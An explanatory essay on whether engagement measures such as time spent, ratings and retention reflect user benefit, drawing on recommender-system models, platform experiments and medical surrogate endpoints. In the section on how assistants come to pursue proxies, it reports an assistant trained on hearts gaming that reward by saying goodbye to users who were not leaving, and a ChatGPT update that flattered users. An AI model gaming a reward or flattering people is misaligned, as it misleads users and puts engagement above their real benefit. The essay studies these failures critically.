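# When time spent reflects user benefit: music, news, education, companionship, health advice and AI assistants

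## What are engagement proxies, and what counts as benefit?

Companies that run digital products record how much people use them and often treat heavier use as a sign that people are better off. This inference is more reliable for some uses than for others. An hour of playing music and an hour of trying to get one medical question answered both appear in a usage log as a sixty-minute session. The listener probably got what they wanted, but the person with the medical question may have got an answer only in the last minute, or not at all, and would have preferred a five-minute visit.

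An *engagement proxy* is a measure of use, such as minutes or return visits, that stands in for benefit to the user. *User benefit* is how much the use helps the person, judged by a stated outcome such as mood, learning or health. A *domain* is a kind of use with its own purpose and outcome, such as learning algebra or seeking company. A proxy may predict benefit well in one domain and badly in another, even within a single product. This makes engagement with AI assistants such as ChatGPT hard to interpret, because people do homework, ask about symptoms and look for company in the same chat window.

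### What companies count

| Proxy | What the company counts | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | Items that a user opens | A title can promise what the item lacks |
| Minutes | Time spent watching, listening or chatting | A slow or confusing product also takes time |
| Sessions | Separate visits | An unsolved problem brings people back |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a stated period | So do habit and a lack of alternatives |
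| Ratings | Stars, thumbs or hearts | Few people rate, and they may be unlike the rest |

Definitions vary from company to company. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a user of Meta's assistant as retained if they are active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Another Meta paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), uses two measures for the company's social chatbots. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in a test window in which a user engages at all. "Depth" is the average amount of use among people who engaged at least once. Depth can rise even when nobody chats more. If three people chat for 10, 20 and 60 minutes, depth is 30 minutes, and if the 10-minute user then leaves for good, it rises to 40.

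Companies rely on such numbers because they are cheap, quick to collect and available for every user. Surveys lack these advantages. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff, points out that people do not come to a platform to fill in forms, that too many questions tire them, and that some types of people are more likely to answer than others. Voluntary ratings are also scarce. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart.

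Netflix has also made the most explicit reasoned case for treating use as evidence of value. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, note that the company's revenue came only from monthly fees and that members could easily cancel. A member who stays is therefore presumably getting something worth the fee, so retention tracks value. But retention changes slowly. If half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs roughly 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Viewing time is easier to shift, and the company had observed that when it improved, retention tended to improve too. Viewing time therefore serves as a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for value. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, in *Deep learning for recommender systems*, also link retention to value, calling satisfaction "tightly coupled" to the likelihood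 that a member stays.

This argument is reasonable for a film service with a flat fee, though members also stay because they forget to cancel. It is weaker for a business that earns from advertising, where an extra hour brings in money whether or not anyone valued it. Even at Netflix, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say, counting hours gives far too much credit to long television series. They also say they could not tell whether a shorter wait before the first play was good or bad, since a member who skips a few titles may find a better film.

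### From stars to surveys

Early systems asked people for ratings. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, a filter for the discussion forum Usenet, invited readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, as Partnership on AI recounts. When Netflix's main business was mailing DVDs, it predicted star ratings, partly because a rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behavior. By the mid-2000s Google News chose stories based on a reader's click history.

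A second weakness of star ratings was that viewers rated the videos they loved and ignored the rest. A chart in YouTube's 2009 post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars, so the ratings did little to separate good videos from adequate ones.

Clicks had a different flaw, because they rewarded a video's thumbnail and title more than its content. In 2012 YouTube changed its suggestions to favor watch time, explaining, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". The company accepted an immediate 20% drop in views. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

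By 2021 YouTube was describing "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers give four or five stars in a survey. The company surveys some viewers and uses a machine-learning model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Such surveys are now common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual items. The predictions are weak, though. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Surveys also add to the older signals rather than replace them. YouTube's help pages list surveys as a way to understand satisfaction beyond watch time.

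### What could count as benefit

A survey answer about a video is only one measure of benefit. Researchers use several others, which differ in what they can detect.

*Momentary affect* is how a person feels at the time. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about their mood during the day, so it picks up the effects of small events but misses benefits that come later. *Life satisfaction* is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, typically on a numbered scale. Because it covers nearly everything that matters to the person, one app rarely changes it much. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to a ranking algorithm, the system that decides which items a user sees and in what order, seldom affect well-being enough for an ordinary platform experiment to detect.

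*Objective outcomes* are results that do not depend on how anyone feels about the product. A test score can show whether a pupil learned algebra, and a medical record can show whether a patient got treatment in time. These outcomes are the obvious choice when people use a product for a definite goal, but they are little help when people listen to music for pleasure.

*Considered approval* is what a person endorses on reflection, rather than what they do in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who goes by behavior will refill the bowl, but the guest may want it taken away. If the bowl held salad, the guest might welcome the refill. The paper's formal model of impulsive use treats the reflective judgment as the person's real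 preference. This choice is as much philosophical as empirical, because it gives no weight to the pleasure of eating the chips.

Economists also ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a month, ideally with a real payment so that the answer has consequences. This puts very different products on one scale, but the amount also depends on how rich the person is, how strong the habit is, and whether all their friends are still using the product.

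These measures can contradict one another. Some people will leave Facebook for a month only if someone pays them, so Facebook benefits them if payment is the measure. Yet when researchers paid people to deactivate it for four weeks, in a trial on Partnership on AI's reading list, measures of well-being rose slightly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite similar experiments in which people induced to quit social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

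People can also be satisfied with inaccurate content. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but does not want to recommend it. The company considers clicks, watch time and surveys good guides for music and entertainment, and adds human judgments of accuracy and expertise for news and science. Conversely, a student working through hard algebra problems for an hour would be in a low mood during that time but do better on a test afterwards.

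Saying that a product is good for its users means little without naming the outcome, and the sensible outcome depends on the domain. For a patient with one medical question, whether the answer was right and led to suitable care matters much more than whether the conversation was pleasant.

### How an assistant comes to pursue a proxy

A measure of use can lead an assistant to keep people talking even if nobody instructs it to. The measure can have this effect through the assistant's training, the choice of which version to release, and the goals a company sets for its staff.

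Training is the most direct of these. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score comes partly from users' reactions, the model learns to produce whatever earns those reactions. Han and colleagues did this with hearts, training a second model on a million past responses to predict which would receive a heart, then using its predictions as a reward for the assistant. They trained three versions, with weights on the heart reward of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version.

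With live users, the version with a weight of 0.1 earned 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 earned 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on expert judgments, fell by 4% at a weight of 0.1 and by 16% at 0.3. The most heavily optimized version also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one, and the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the assistant said goodbye repeatedly to people who had shown no sign of leaving.

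This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Hearts were fair evidence of a good conversation as long as nothing in the system was optimized to produce them.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. This links one engagement proxy to another, but a separate test is needed to show whether either goes with benefit. Nie and colleagues trained their chatbots with a reward based mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. Predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up helped to select training examples. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored one version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, yet depth of engagement fell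 by 2.9%. The team caught this failure because it measured engagement directly. The same test would not have shown a gap between engagement and users' well-being.

That test was an *A/B test*, in which a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and other users another, then compares the results. Random assignment makes this a sound way to find out how a change affects what is measured, but the company can still measure the wrong thing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested several candidate updates to ChatGPT on some of its users in April 2025. Users preferred the responses from one update and were more likely to return daily. Staff responsible for the assistant's tone thought it felt off, but the company released it anyway. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*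 (2025), the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in training. The update flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, behavior known as sycophancy, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after releasing it.

The length of a test also matters. Nie and colleagues compared versions over seven days, whereas Netflix ran its tests for two to six months. A week is too short to see much change in someone's learning, health or friendships, and even changes in use over a week can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

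Company goals shape products indirectly, by determining which test results count as a success. Fortune reported that corporate metrics guided both how YouTube paid its staff and how it built its recommendation system. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) prioritizes whether people leave having done what they came for over time spent or clicks, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that two months after that statement, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

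Return visits are a better target than minutes for an assistant, since a quick, correct answer no longer counts against it. But they don't separate good answers from bad ones. The patient from the opening example might come back the next day because the first answer was good, or because it didn't help and they still need one.

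## Why can longer use mean opposite things?

Long visits are as ambiguous as return visits. Some people stay because the next item is worth their time, and others because they find it hard to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues turned their example of the absent-minded party guest into a mathematical model of this problem. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, regardless of advertising revenue. It can still fail at this because it infers what people want from what they do. Removing the profit motive alone would therefore not make session length a good measure of benefit.

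### A user with two selves

The model follows one person through a stream of items, such as short videos. Two selves share control of the person's behavior. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just finished, while the reflective self looks ahead and weighs the visit against other things the person could do. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *Value*, v, is how much an average item is worth to the reflective self while it still wants more.
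- *Span*, q, is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *Moreishness*, p, is the chance that an item makes the user take another on impulse.
- The *outside option*, W, is what the person would gain by spending the time of one item elsewhere.

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may later lose control.

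A visit then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. In the wanted part, each item brings an average net gain of v − W. After each item, the reflective self wants to stop with probability 1 − q, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or five items if that probability is one in five. The average total gain from this part is therefore (v − W)/(1 − q). Impulse doesn't change it, because the reflective self would have continued anyway.

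Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but impulse can still carry the person on. Each item has this effect with probability p, so the unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Every unwanted item costs W, the value of whatever the person could have been doing, and the total cost is pW/(1 − p). Expected benefit is the gain minus this cost:

E[S] = max( (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0 )

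The zero is there because someone who expects to lose from a visit doesn't make one. For a user who takes part, the expected length in items is the sum of the two parts:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Span and moreishness both lengthen a visit. Greater span does so by adding items that the reflective self wants, and greater moreishness by adding items that it doesn't. Suppose that W is 1 and an average item is worth 2:

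| Version of the product | Span q | Moreishness p | Average length | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wider span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The wider span might come from a larger supply of good videos, and the extra moreishness from a feature that starts the next video automatically. An A/B test of either change would show average session length doubling, so a company that looks only at its usage log would see the same improvement. But the extra videos double the benefit to users, while the automatic start eliminates it.

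Looking at the full distribution of session lengths instead of the average doesn't help much, because in the model, swapping the values of span and moreishness leaves that distribution unchanged. For example, when content has a value of 3, a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of 0.8, sessions average 14 items and the benefit is 16. With a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.9, every session length is as likely as before, but the benefit is 1.

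### Chips, salad and the choice of content

A platform can set the hidden quantities p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing things it can observe, such as the topics and formats of videos. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach the *content manifold*.

Going by what people consume works well if the content a platform can offer is like salad, and badly if it is like chips. A restaurant at least knows the nutritional content of its dishes. A platform has no such information about its videos, and people keep inventing new kinds of content, so a well-meaning company can offer content that is like chips while believing it is like salad.

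On one of the paper's three manifolds, the platform can improve only quality. Moreishness stays at zero while span and value rise together, so visits become longer and better, and maximizing their length is the right policy.

On another, the platform can change only moreishness (p). Benefit is highest when p is zero and falls as p rises, even though visits get longer. Maximizing length leaves the user with no benefit. As long as the benefit is positive, the user keeps visiting, and a slightly higher p makes visits slightly longer, so no such p can maximize length. Once the benefit is negative, the user stays away and the length is zero. The maximum must therefore be where the benefit is exactly zero, which in the example above is at p = 5/6.

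The remaining manifold is probably the most realistic, since gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Value rises with moreishness as v = v₀ + αp, where v₀ is the value of content with no moreishness and α sets how fast value rises. With the starting point in the table and α = 1, raising p from 0 to about 0.55 lengthens visits from 5 items to 6.2 and increases the benefit from 5 to 6.5. Beyond that, visits keep getting longer but the benefit shrinks, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, when visits average 14.5 items. A company that compared small early changes with a survey might correctly find that longer sessions were better, then wrongly assume that this would remain true as sessions kept getting longer.

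If a platform keeps raising moreishness in this way, the model predicts that use will climb steadily and then drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the platform's heaviest users. People have different outside options, so some leave earlier than others. Average session length among those who remain can keep rising while the platform loses users, so the number of people who choose to visit provides information that minutes per visitor do not.

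Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) object in *System-2 Recommenders* that this all-or-nothing choice is unrealistic, because people can also visit more or less often. In their model, a moreish session raises the chance of another visit only briefly, whereas a useful session raises it for longer. They prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can separate the two effects by looking at when people return. But they tested the method only on synthetic data, and they leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning however little they benefit. Returns are therefore likely to be a poorer guide to benefit in domains where strong habits form.

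### Divergence without impulse

Moreishness is only one reason why longer use may not mean more benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that holds users longest benefits them less than other available content would, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have both a wider span and a lower value. Content with a wide span and low value does harm even if nobody acts on impulse. They give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

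Suppose W is 1 and moreishness is zero. If a good tutorial has a value of 3 per item and a span of 0.8, people watch 5 items and get a benefit of 10. If a padded one has a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.9, they watch 10 items and get a benefit of 5. It makes sense for viewers of the padded tutorial to keep watching, since they still have something to learn and each item is worth more than the time it takes, but they would have been better off with the good tutorial.

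The paper also shows that maximizing length is nearly harmless when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. It puts a limit on how much users can lose in this case. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, the value per item is always within 0.1 of 2, and the best content holds people for five items. If content is chosen by length, users then lose at most about 1.1 out of a benefit of around 5. Most of this possible loss comes from differences in value, which matter more in longer sessions because the user loses a little on every item.

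Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find another gap between engagement and benefit in a model where users have no impulsive self. At each visit, users pick whatever appeals to them most at that moment, whether it's one of the platform's suggestions or something else. Most prefer popular items, while a minority loves niche ones. The platform doesn't know at first who belongs to which group, but it can learn from their choices. It measures engagement by how often people accept a suggestion, so an item they mildly like counts as much as one they love.

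The researchers' one-page summary, *On the Perils of Optimizing the Measurable*, uses assumptions simple enough to work through for a single round. Suppose one user in ten is a niche fan. A popular item has a utility of 1 for everyone, and a niche item has a utility of 9 for fans and −1 for everyone else, with some random variation from one choice to the next. If the platform suggests two popular items, people accept one of them 84% of the time and average utility is 1.86. If it suggests one popular and one niche item, they accept one only 78% of the time, but average utility rises to 2.17. Most users do a little worse in that round, but the fans gain enough to raise the average.

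Over repeated visits, the platform can reduce this sacrifice by learning who the fans are. But Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement shows only popular items, so the fans never reveal their taste. A policy that starts with a mixture and then adapts to each person comes close to the best possible engagement and utility, provided the platform gives enough weight to the future. Besbes and colleagues describe its gain in utility over always showing popular items as significant and its loss of engagement as minimal, but a company that chose between the two policies by engagement alone would still reject the better, adaptive policy.

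### Why domains should differ

These models compare kinds of content but do not rank whole domains, such as learning algebra, following the news or seeking company. One can infer from them, though no one has proved, that time spent should reflect benefit better in some domains than in others because of six features: impulse, satiation, when the benefit arrives, whether the time is a burden, whether effort is needed, and what the use displaces.

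Impulse corresponds to p. Longer use should be a weaker sign of benefit when items are short and the next one arrives without the user deciding to continue. The product's design matters as well as the domain. Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay as increasing moreishness. They treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness and low value, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. A break should hardly affect people who still want more, but it should shorten many visits that only impulse was prolonging. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that ends every answer with an offer to do more is a little like a video site with autoplay.

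Satiation is how quickly a person has had enough. In an alternative version of the model, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.8, the first item is worth 2 and the outside option is worth 1, only the first four items are worth more than the outside option. A news reader may reach this point quickly, because a sixth article on the same event adds little, whereas someone playing music in the background may not reach it for hours. A two-hour session is therefore more suspicious where people satiate early.

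People can judge a product better when they feel its benefit soon after using it. The model requires users to estimate accurately what a visit is worth to them. This is plausible for music, since listeners feel most of the benefit as they listen and can stop when it fades. It is much less plausible for health advice, because a person may not know for weeks whether the advice was right. Until then, their decision to stay or return reflects how good the advice seemed.

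In some domains people use a product to get a task done, so a worse product can increase use by making the task take longer. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug caused people to see very poor results. The number of different searches per person rose by over 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per person rose by over 30% because they clicked on more ads.

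Kohavi and colleagues responded by splitting monthly searches into the number of users, visits per user and searches per visit. They wanted visits per user to rise, reasoning that satisfied people return. They wanted searches per task to fall, but only if people completed the task, since fewer searches can also mean that people gave up. Likewise, a short conversation with an assistant is a good sign only if the user completed the task.

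When an activity takes effort, impulse can shorten it instead of prolonging it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse can only prolong a visit, but someone facing a page of hard exercises is more likely to stop too soon. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) distinguish an item's enrichment, its real worth to the person, from its temptation, its immediate appeal. They conclude that recommending only the most enriching items is not enough, because people may not choose them. One of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. Some moreishness may therefore be useful in education, and an extra half hour of difficult practice is probably a better sign than an extra half hour of scrolling. That no longer holds if the product keeps people practicing by making the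 exercises too easy.

Displacement corresponds to W, the value of a person's outside option, which appears in the formula for benefit but not in the formula for length. With a value of 2, a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5, an average visit lasts six items for anyone who takes part. That visit is worth 7 to a person whose outside option is 0.5, but only 1 to a person whose outside option is 1.5. Anwar and colleagues contrast someone who would otherwise spend their free time doomscrolling with a student who is putting off revision for an important exam. A platform helps the first person by being engaging enough to keep them, and helps the student by recommending nothing tempting, or nothing at all. Usage logs don't show what either person would have done instead.

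These features can change within one product, even for one person. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, imagines a listener who wants calm music at work and a favorite singer's more distracting songs in the evening. The listener plays the singer's songs for longer on both occasions, but they serve the listener's purpose only in the evening. Shirali makes the same point about chatbots. A long conversation may suit a student, while an engineer with a quick question wants a short one. A therapy chatbot may prolong a conversation by validating the person's feelings while delaying real progress.

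Users can sometimes correct an algorithm that misreads them by refusing content they would enjoy but don't want more of. In Shirali's model, if a tempting item holds someone for 20 minutes and the item they really want holds them for 10, they must turn down the tempting one more than half the time before the algorithm has any reason to prefer the other. They also give up some immediate reward with each refusal, so only people who look far enough ahead find it worthwhile. A small but deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes correcting the algorithm much easier. Engagement should therefore be a better proxy for user benefit in products that give people an easy way to say what they want.

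### What the models leave out

All of this work shows what can happen under stated assumptions. Nobody has directly measured p, q and v for music, news or AI assistants, so the work doesn't show how often longer use comes with less benefit.

The assumption that items are independent is especially doubtful for an assistant. Kleinberg and colleagues draw every item from the same distribution, whatever came before it. That simplification is tolerable for a feed of short videos, but a lesson on quadratic equations helps someone more if they have understood the lesson on factoring, and each message in a conversation depends on the previous ones. A wrong answer early in a medical conversation can make everything after it useless, however long the person stays.

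The models also hold people's tastes fixed, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may play a large part in overuse. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommendation systems learn mainly from fast, emotional reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. The systems then show people more of what provoked those reactions and train on their responses. If so, a platform could gradually make its existing content more moreish for a particular person. Lerman's paper synthesizes other people's research and doesn't measure the size of this effect. Tastes can also change for the better, as when someone grows to love a kind of music they found dull at first, and a model with fixed tastes would undervalue the early hours of listening.

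Finally, the result that a ten-item visit can be worth nothing depends on treating the reflective self as the true one. In the moreish version of the worked example, the five unwanted items add nothing but lost time. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, at 0.6 per unwanted item, the visit would be worth 3. People's reflective judgments can also be mistaken, as when someone who badly needs rest disapproves of every evening spent watching films. Anwar and colleagues avoid choosing between the selves by defining enrichment as whatever the person genuinely wants to optimize, but a researcher measuring it must still decide which of the person's answers to believe. Even if the researcher decides correctly, whether a designer may override what people choose in the moment is a separate question about autonomy.

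## How can a proxy be tested against benefit?

Nobody has measured span or moreishness directly, but researchers can measure time spent and benefit separately and check whether they change together. The simplest way is to ask people. In 2017 and 2018, Moment, an iPhone app that tracked screen time, asked its users a yes-or-no question about each of their apps: "Are you happy with your time spent?" In a pool of about 200,000 iPhone users, those who were happy with their time on Facebook averaged 22 minutes a day, and those who were unhappy averaged 59.

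Other apps showed the same pattern. Thrive Global published averages of 26 minutes for happy Instagram users and 54 for unhappy ones, and 33 and 74 minutes for YouTube. Quartz looked at ratings for most of 2017 and found no app with at least 1,000 ratings on which happy users spent longer than unhappy users. This was true even of Spotify, where only 4% of users were unhappy with their time, compared with 61% on Facebook.

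Moment's founder, Kevin Holesh, concluded that each app has a "happiness breaking point", which he put at 20 minutes a day for Facebook. The Washington Times (2017) went further, writing that the puzzle game Candy Crush Saga "caused unhappiness" in 71% of the people who played it for at least 46 minutes a day.

The survey can't support either claim, because Moment recorded how much people used each app without changing it. Someone who has had a bad day may scroll for longer because they are already unhappy. Someone who has lost their job may have both more free time and a lower mood, whatever Facebook does to them. The question was also about the time itself, so a person who thinks an hour is too long will answer no even if the hour did them no harm. This alone could produce the same pattern for every app.

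Two averages also can't show how much use is too much, since many happy users may have spent more than 22 minutes. The averages differed between data sets as well. The Internet Health Report gives 18 and 47 minutes for Facebook, from data shared in February 2018. The respondents were also unusual. They had all installed Moment, an app for tracking their own phone use, and Thrive Global reported that only about 20,000 of the app's roughly half a million users had recently given ratings.

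Rasmussen, Frydendahl and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Time on Smartphones Well Spent?* that earlier studies had not explained how they chose the apps, defined what it meant to be happy with one, separated different uses of the same app or found out why people felt as they did. To try to fill these gaps, they recruited 70 iPhone users, who used their phone's log of the past week to pick one app they used often and one they used occasionally. Each person then answered the same questions about both.

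In *Is Time on Smartphones Well Spent?*, each person rated one app they used often and one they used occasionally. The frequently used apps scored higher for enjoyment and lower for usefulness, with no significant difference in how well they served personally meaningful goals. People were also more likely to regret their time on the app they used often. When they thought the time was well spent, they mentioned relaxation for the frequent app and function or necessity for the occasional one. Having each person rate both apps removes differences between people, but the apps themselves, such as a game and a banking app, differ in much more than time spent, so the study doesn't show what would happen if someone spent longer on either.

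### Four kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest for a company that wants to know whether it can safely optimize a proxy.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison between people | Do heavier users fare better than lighter users? | Heavy users differ in health, free time and much else |
| Within-person effect | Does a person fare better when they use the product more than usual? | Illness, holidays or bad news can change both use and mood |
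| Deactivation experiment | Are people better off with the product than without it? | The result covers all their use at once |
| Randomized product change | Does this version serve people better than that one? | The result may not carry over to other changes |

Comparing different people can give the opposite result from following the same people over time. Suppose Ana uses an app for 60 minutes a day and rates her mood at 7 out of 10, while Ben uses it for 30 minutes and rates his at 6. Comparing them suggests that more time is better. Yet on days when either of them adds 15 minutes, their mood might drop by half a point. Following each person over time removes the influence of whatever stays fixed, such as Ana's income and temperament, but not of what varies from day to day. Measuring use on Monday and mood on Tuesday helps show that the use came first, but a person who dreads Tuesday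 may scroll more on Monday and feel worse on Tuesday regardless of the scrolling.

A *deactivation experiment* solves this problem by choosing at random who gives up the product. Researchers did this when they paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the design suits AI assistants as well. If B(T) is the benefit from T minutes a day, the experiment estimates

B(T) − B(0)

whereas a company that is considering whether to lengthen sessions needs to know

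B(T + 1) − B(T)

The total benefit of an app and the benefit of one more minute on it can have opposite signs. Suppose each of the first 20 minutes a day brings news from friends and is worth one unit, and each later minute reduces the benefit by 0.2 units. Someone who uses the app for 60 minutes gains 20 units and loses 8, so they would lose 12 units a day by giving it up. An experiment in which they gave it up would correctly show that the app is good for them, even though a sixty-first minute would make them worse off.

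The result of a deactivation also depends on what people do instead (the outside option in Kleinberg and colleagues' model) and on their friends still using the product. A trial that asks people to use the product for half an hour less comes closer to measuring the value of the last minutes of use. But people will probably give up the minutes they care about least, and these may differ from the minutes a new feature would add.

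The value of an extra minute depends on what caused it, so a company has to test the changes it might make. It can do this with A/B tests that measure benefit as well as time spent. A single test can show which of two versions is better for people, but not whether time is a good proxy, because one change might raise both by coincidence. The company needs many tests to see whether the changes that added time were generally the ones that helped.

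### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A trial that measures survival can take many years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as tumor size. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in 1989. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome that matters. Prentice's criterion is that, once S is known, W gives no further information about Y:

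P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For a digital product, W is the version someone gets, S is their time spent and Y is their benefit. The criterion requires that people who spend half an hour benefit equally whichever version they get. The wider-span and more moreish products in the earlier worked example fail it, because visits of the same average length brought very different benefits.

A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment but not for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. Time spent might therefore be a valid proxy for benefit when a video service enlarges its catalog but not when it introduces autoplay.

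Prentice suggested testing a surrogate by predicting the outcome from both the surrogate and the treatment. The surrogate passes if the treatment adds nothing to the prediction. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, explain why passing isn't enough to show causation. Researchers measure the surrogate after treatment, so other factors can influence both the surrogate and the outcome even in a randomized trial.

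The worst failure is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, so suppressing them seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 heart attack survivors one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators ended the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo.

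Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe three ways the surrogate paradox can arise, and each could plausibly occur in digital products. A treatment may cause harm other than through the surrogate, as when late-night notifications bring people back to an app but also wake them up. Something else may improve both the surrogate and the outcome, as free time might increase both app use and happiness. Or the treatment may change the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. For example, a redesign could keep teenagers in an app longer when only older users benefit from staying longer.

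*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) makes the distinction that matters most for engagement. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that patients who do better on the surrogate have better outcomes. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate have a larger effect on the outcome. The paper's main example is breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery, some of whom have no invasive cancer left when the surgeon operates. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no invasive cancer left had less than half the risk of relapse or death at any given time that the other patients had (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a drug's effect on the share of patients with no invasive cancer left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

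Other surrogates do much better. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for one type of early breast cancer, effects on survival without disease explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. A surrogate can also become less valid over time. In ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer, effects on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival, but in a later analysis of 22 trials they explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing choice of treatments after progression weakened the link.

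Much of the evidence that companies cite for engagement compares individual users. Users who gave Meta's assistant more hearts were more likely to return, but this doesn't show that a version that gets more hearts will bring more people back.

### An invented example with four product tests

Suppose a company tests four changes to an app and measures how each affects time spent and benefit. Benefit is in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely users' scores vary. A gain of 0.05 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In a separate survey, people who spend 20% more time than others score 0.1 standard deviations higher. The last column shows the benefit the company would predict for each change if it applied that survey result to the change's effect on time.

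| Change (invented) | Effect on time | Actual effect on benefit | Benefit predicted from heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic play | +10% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| More notifications | +6% | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Better recommendations | +3% | +0.03 | +0.015 |
| Faster search | −5% | +0.04 | −0.025 |

A company that judges changes by time spent will choose automatic play, the most harmful of the four, and reject faster search, the most helpful. If the effects are additive, launching every change that increases time spent would reduce user benefit by 0.04 standard deviations, while launching every change that increases benefit would raise it by 0.07.

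Heavy users are happier in this example, perhaps because they have more free time or more friends on the app. Automatic play gets other people to spend as much time on the app without giving them the circumstances that made the heavy users happy.

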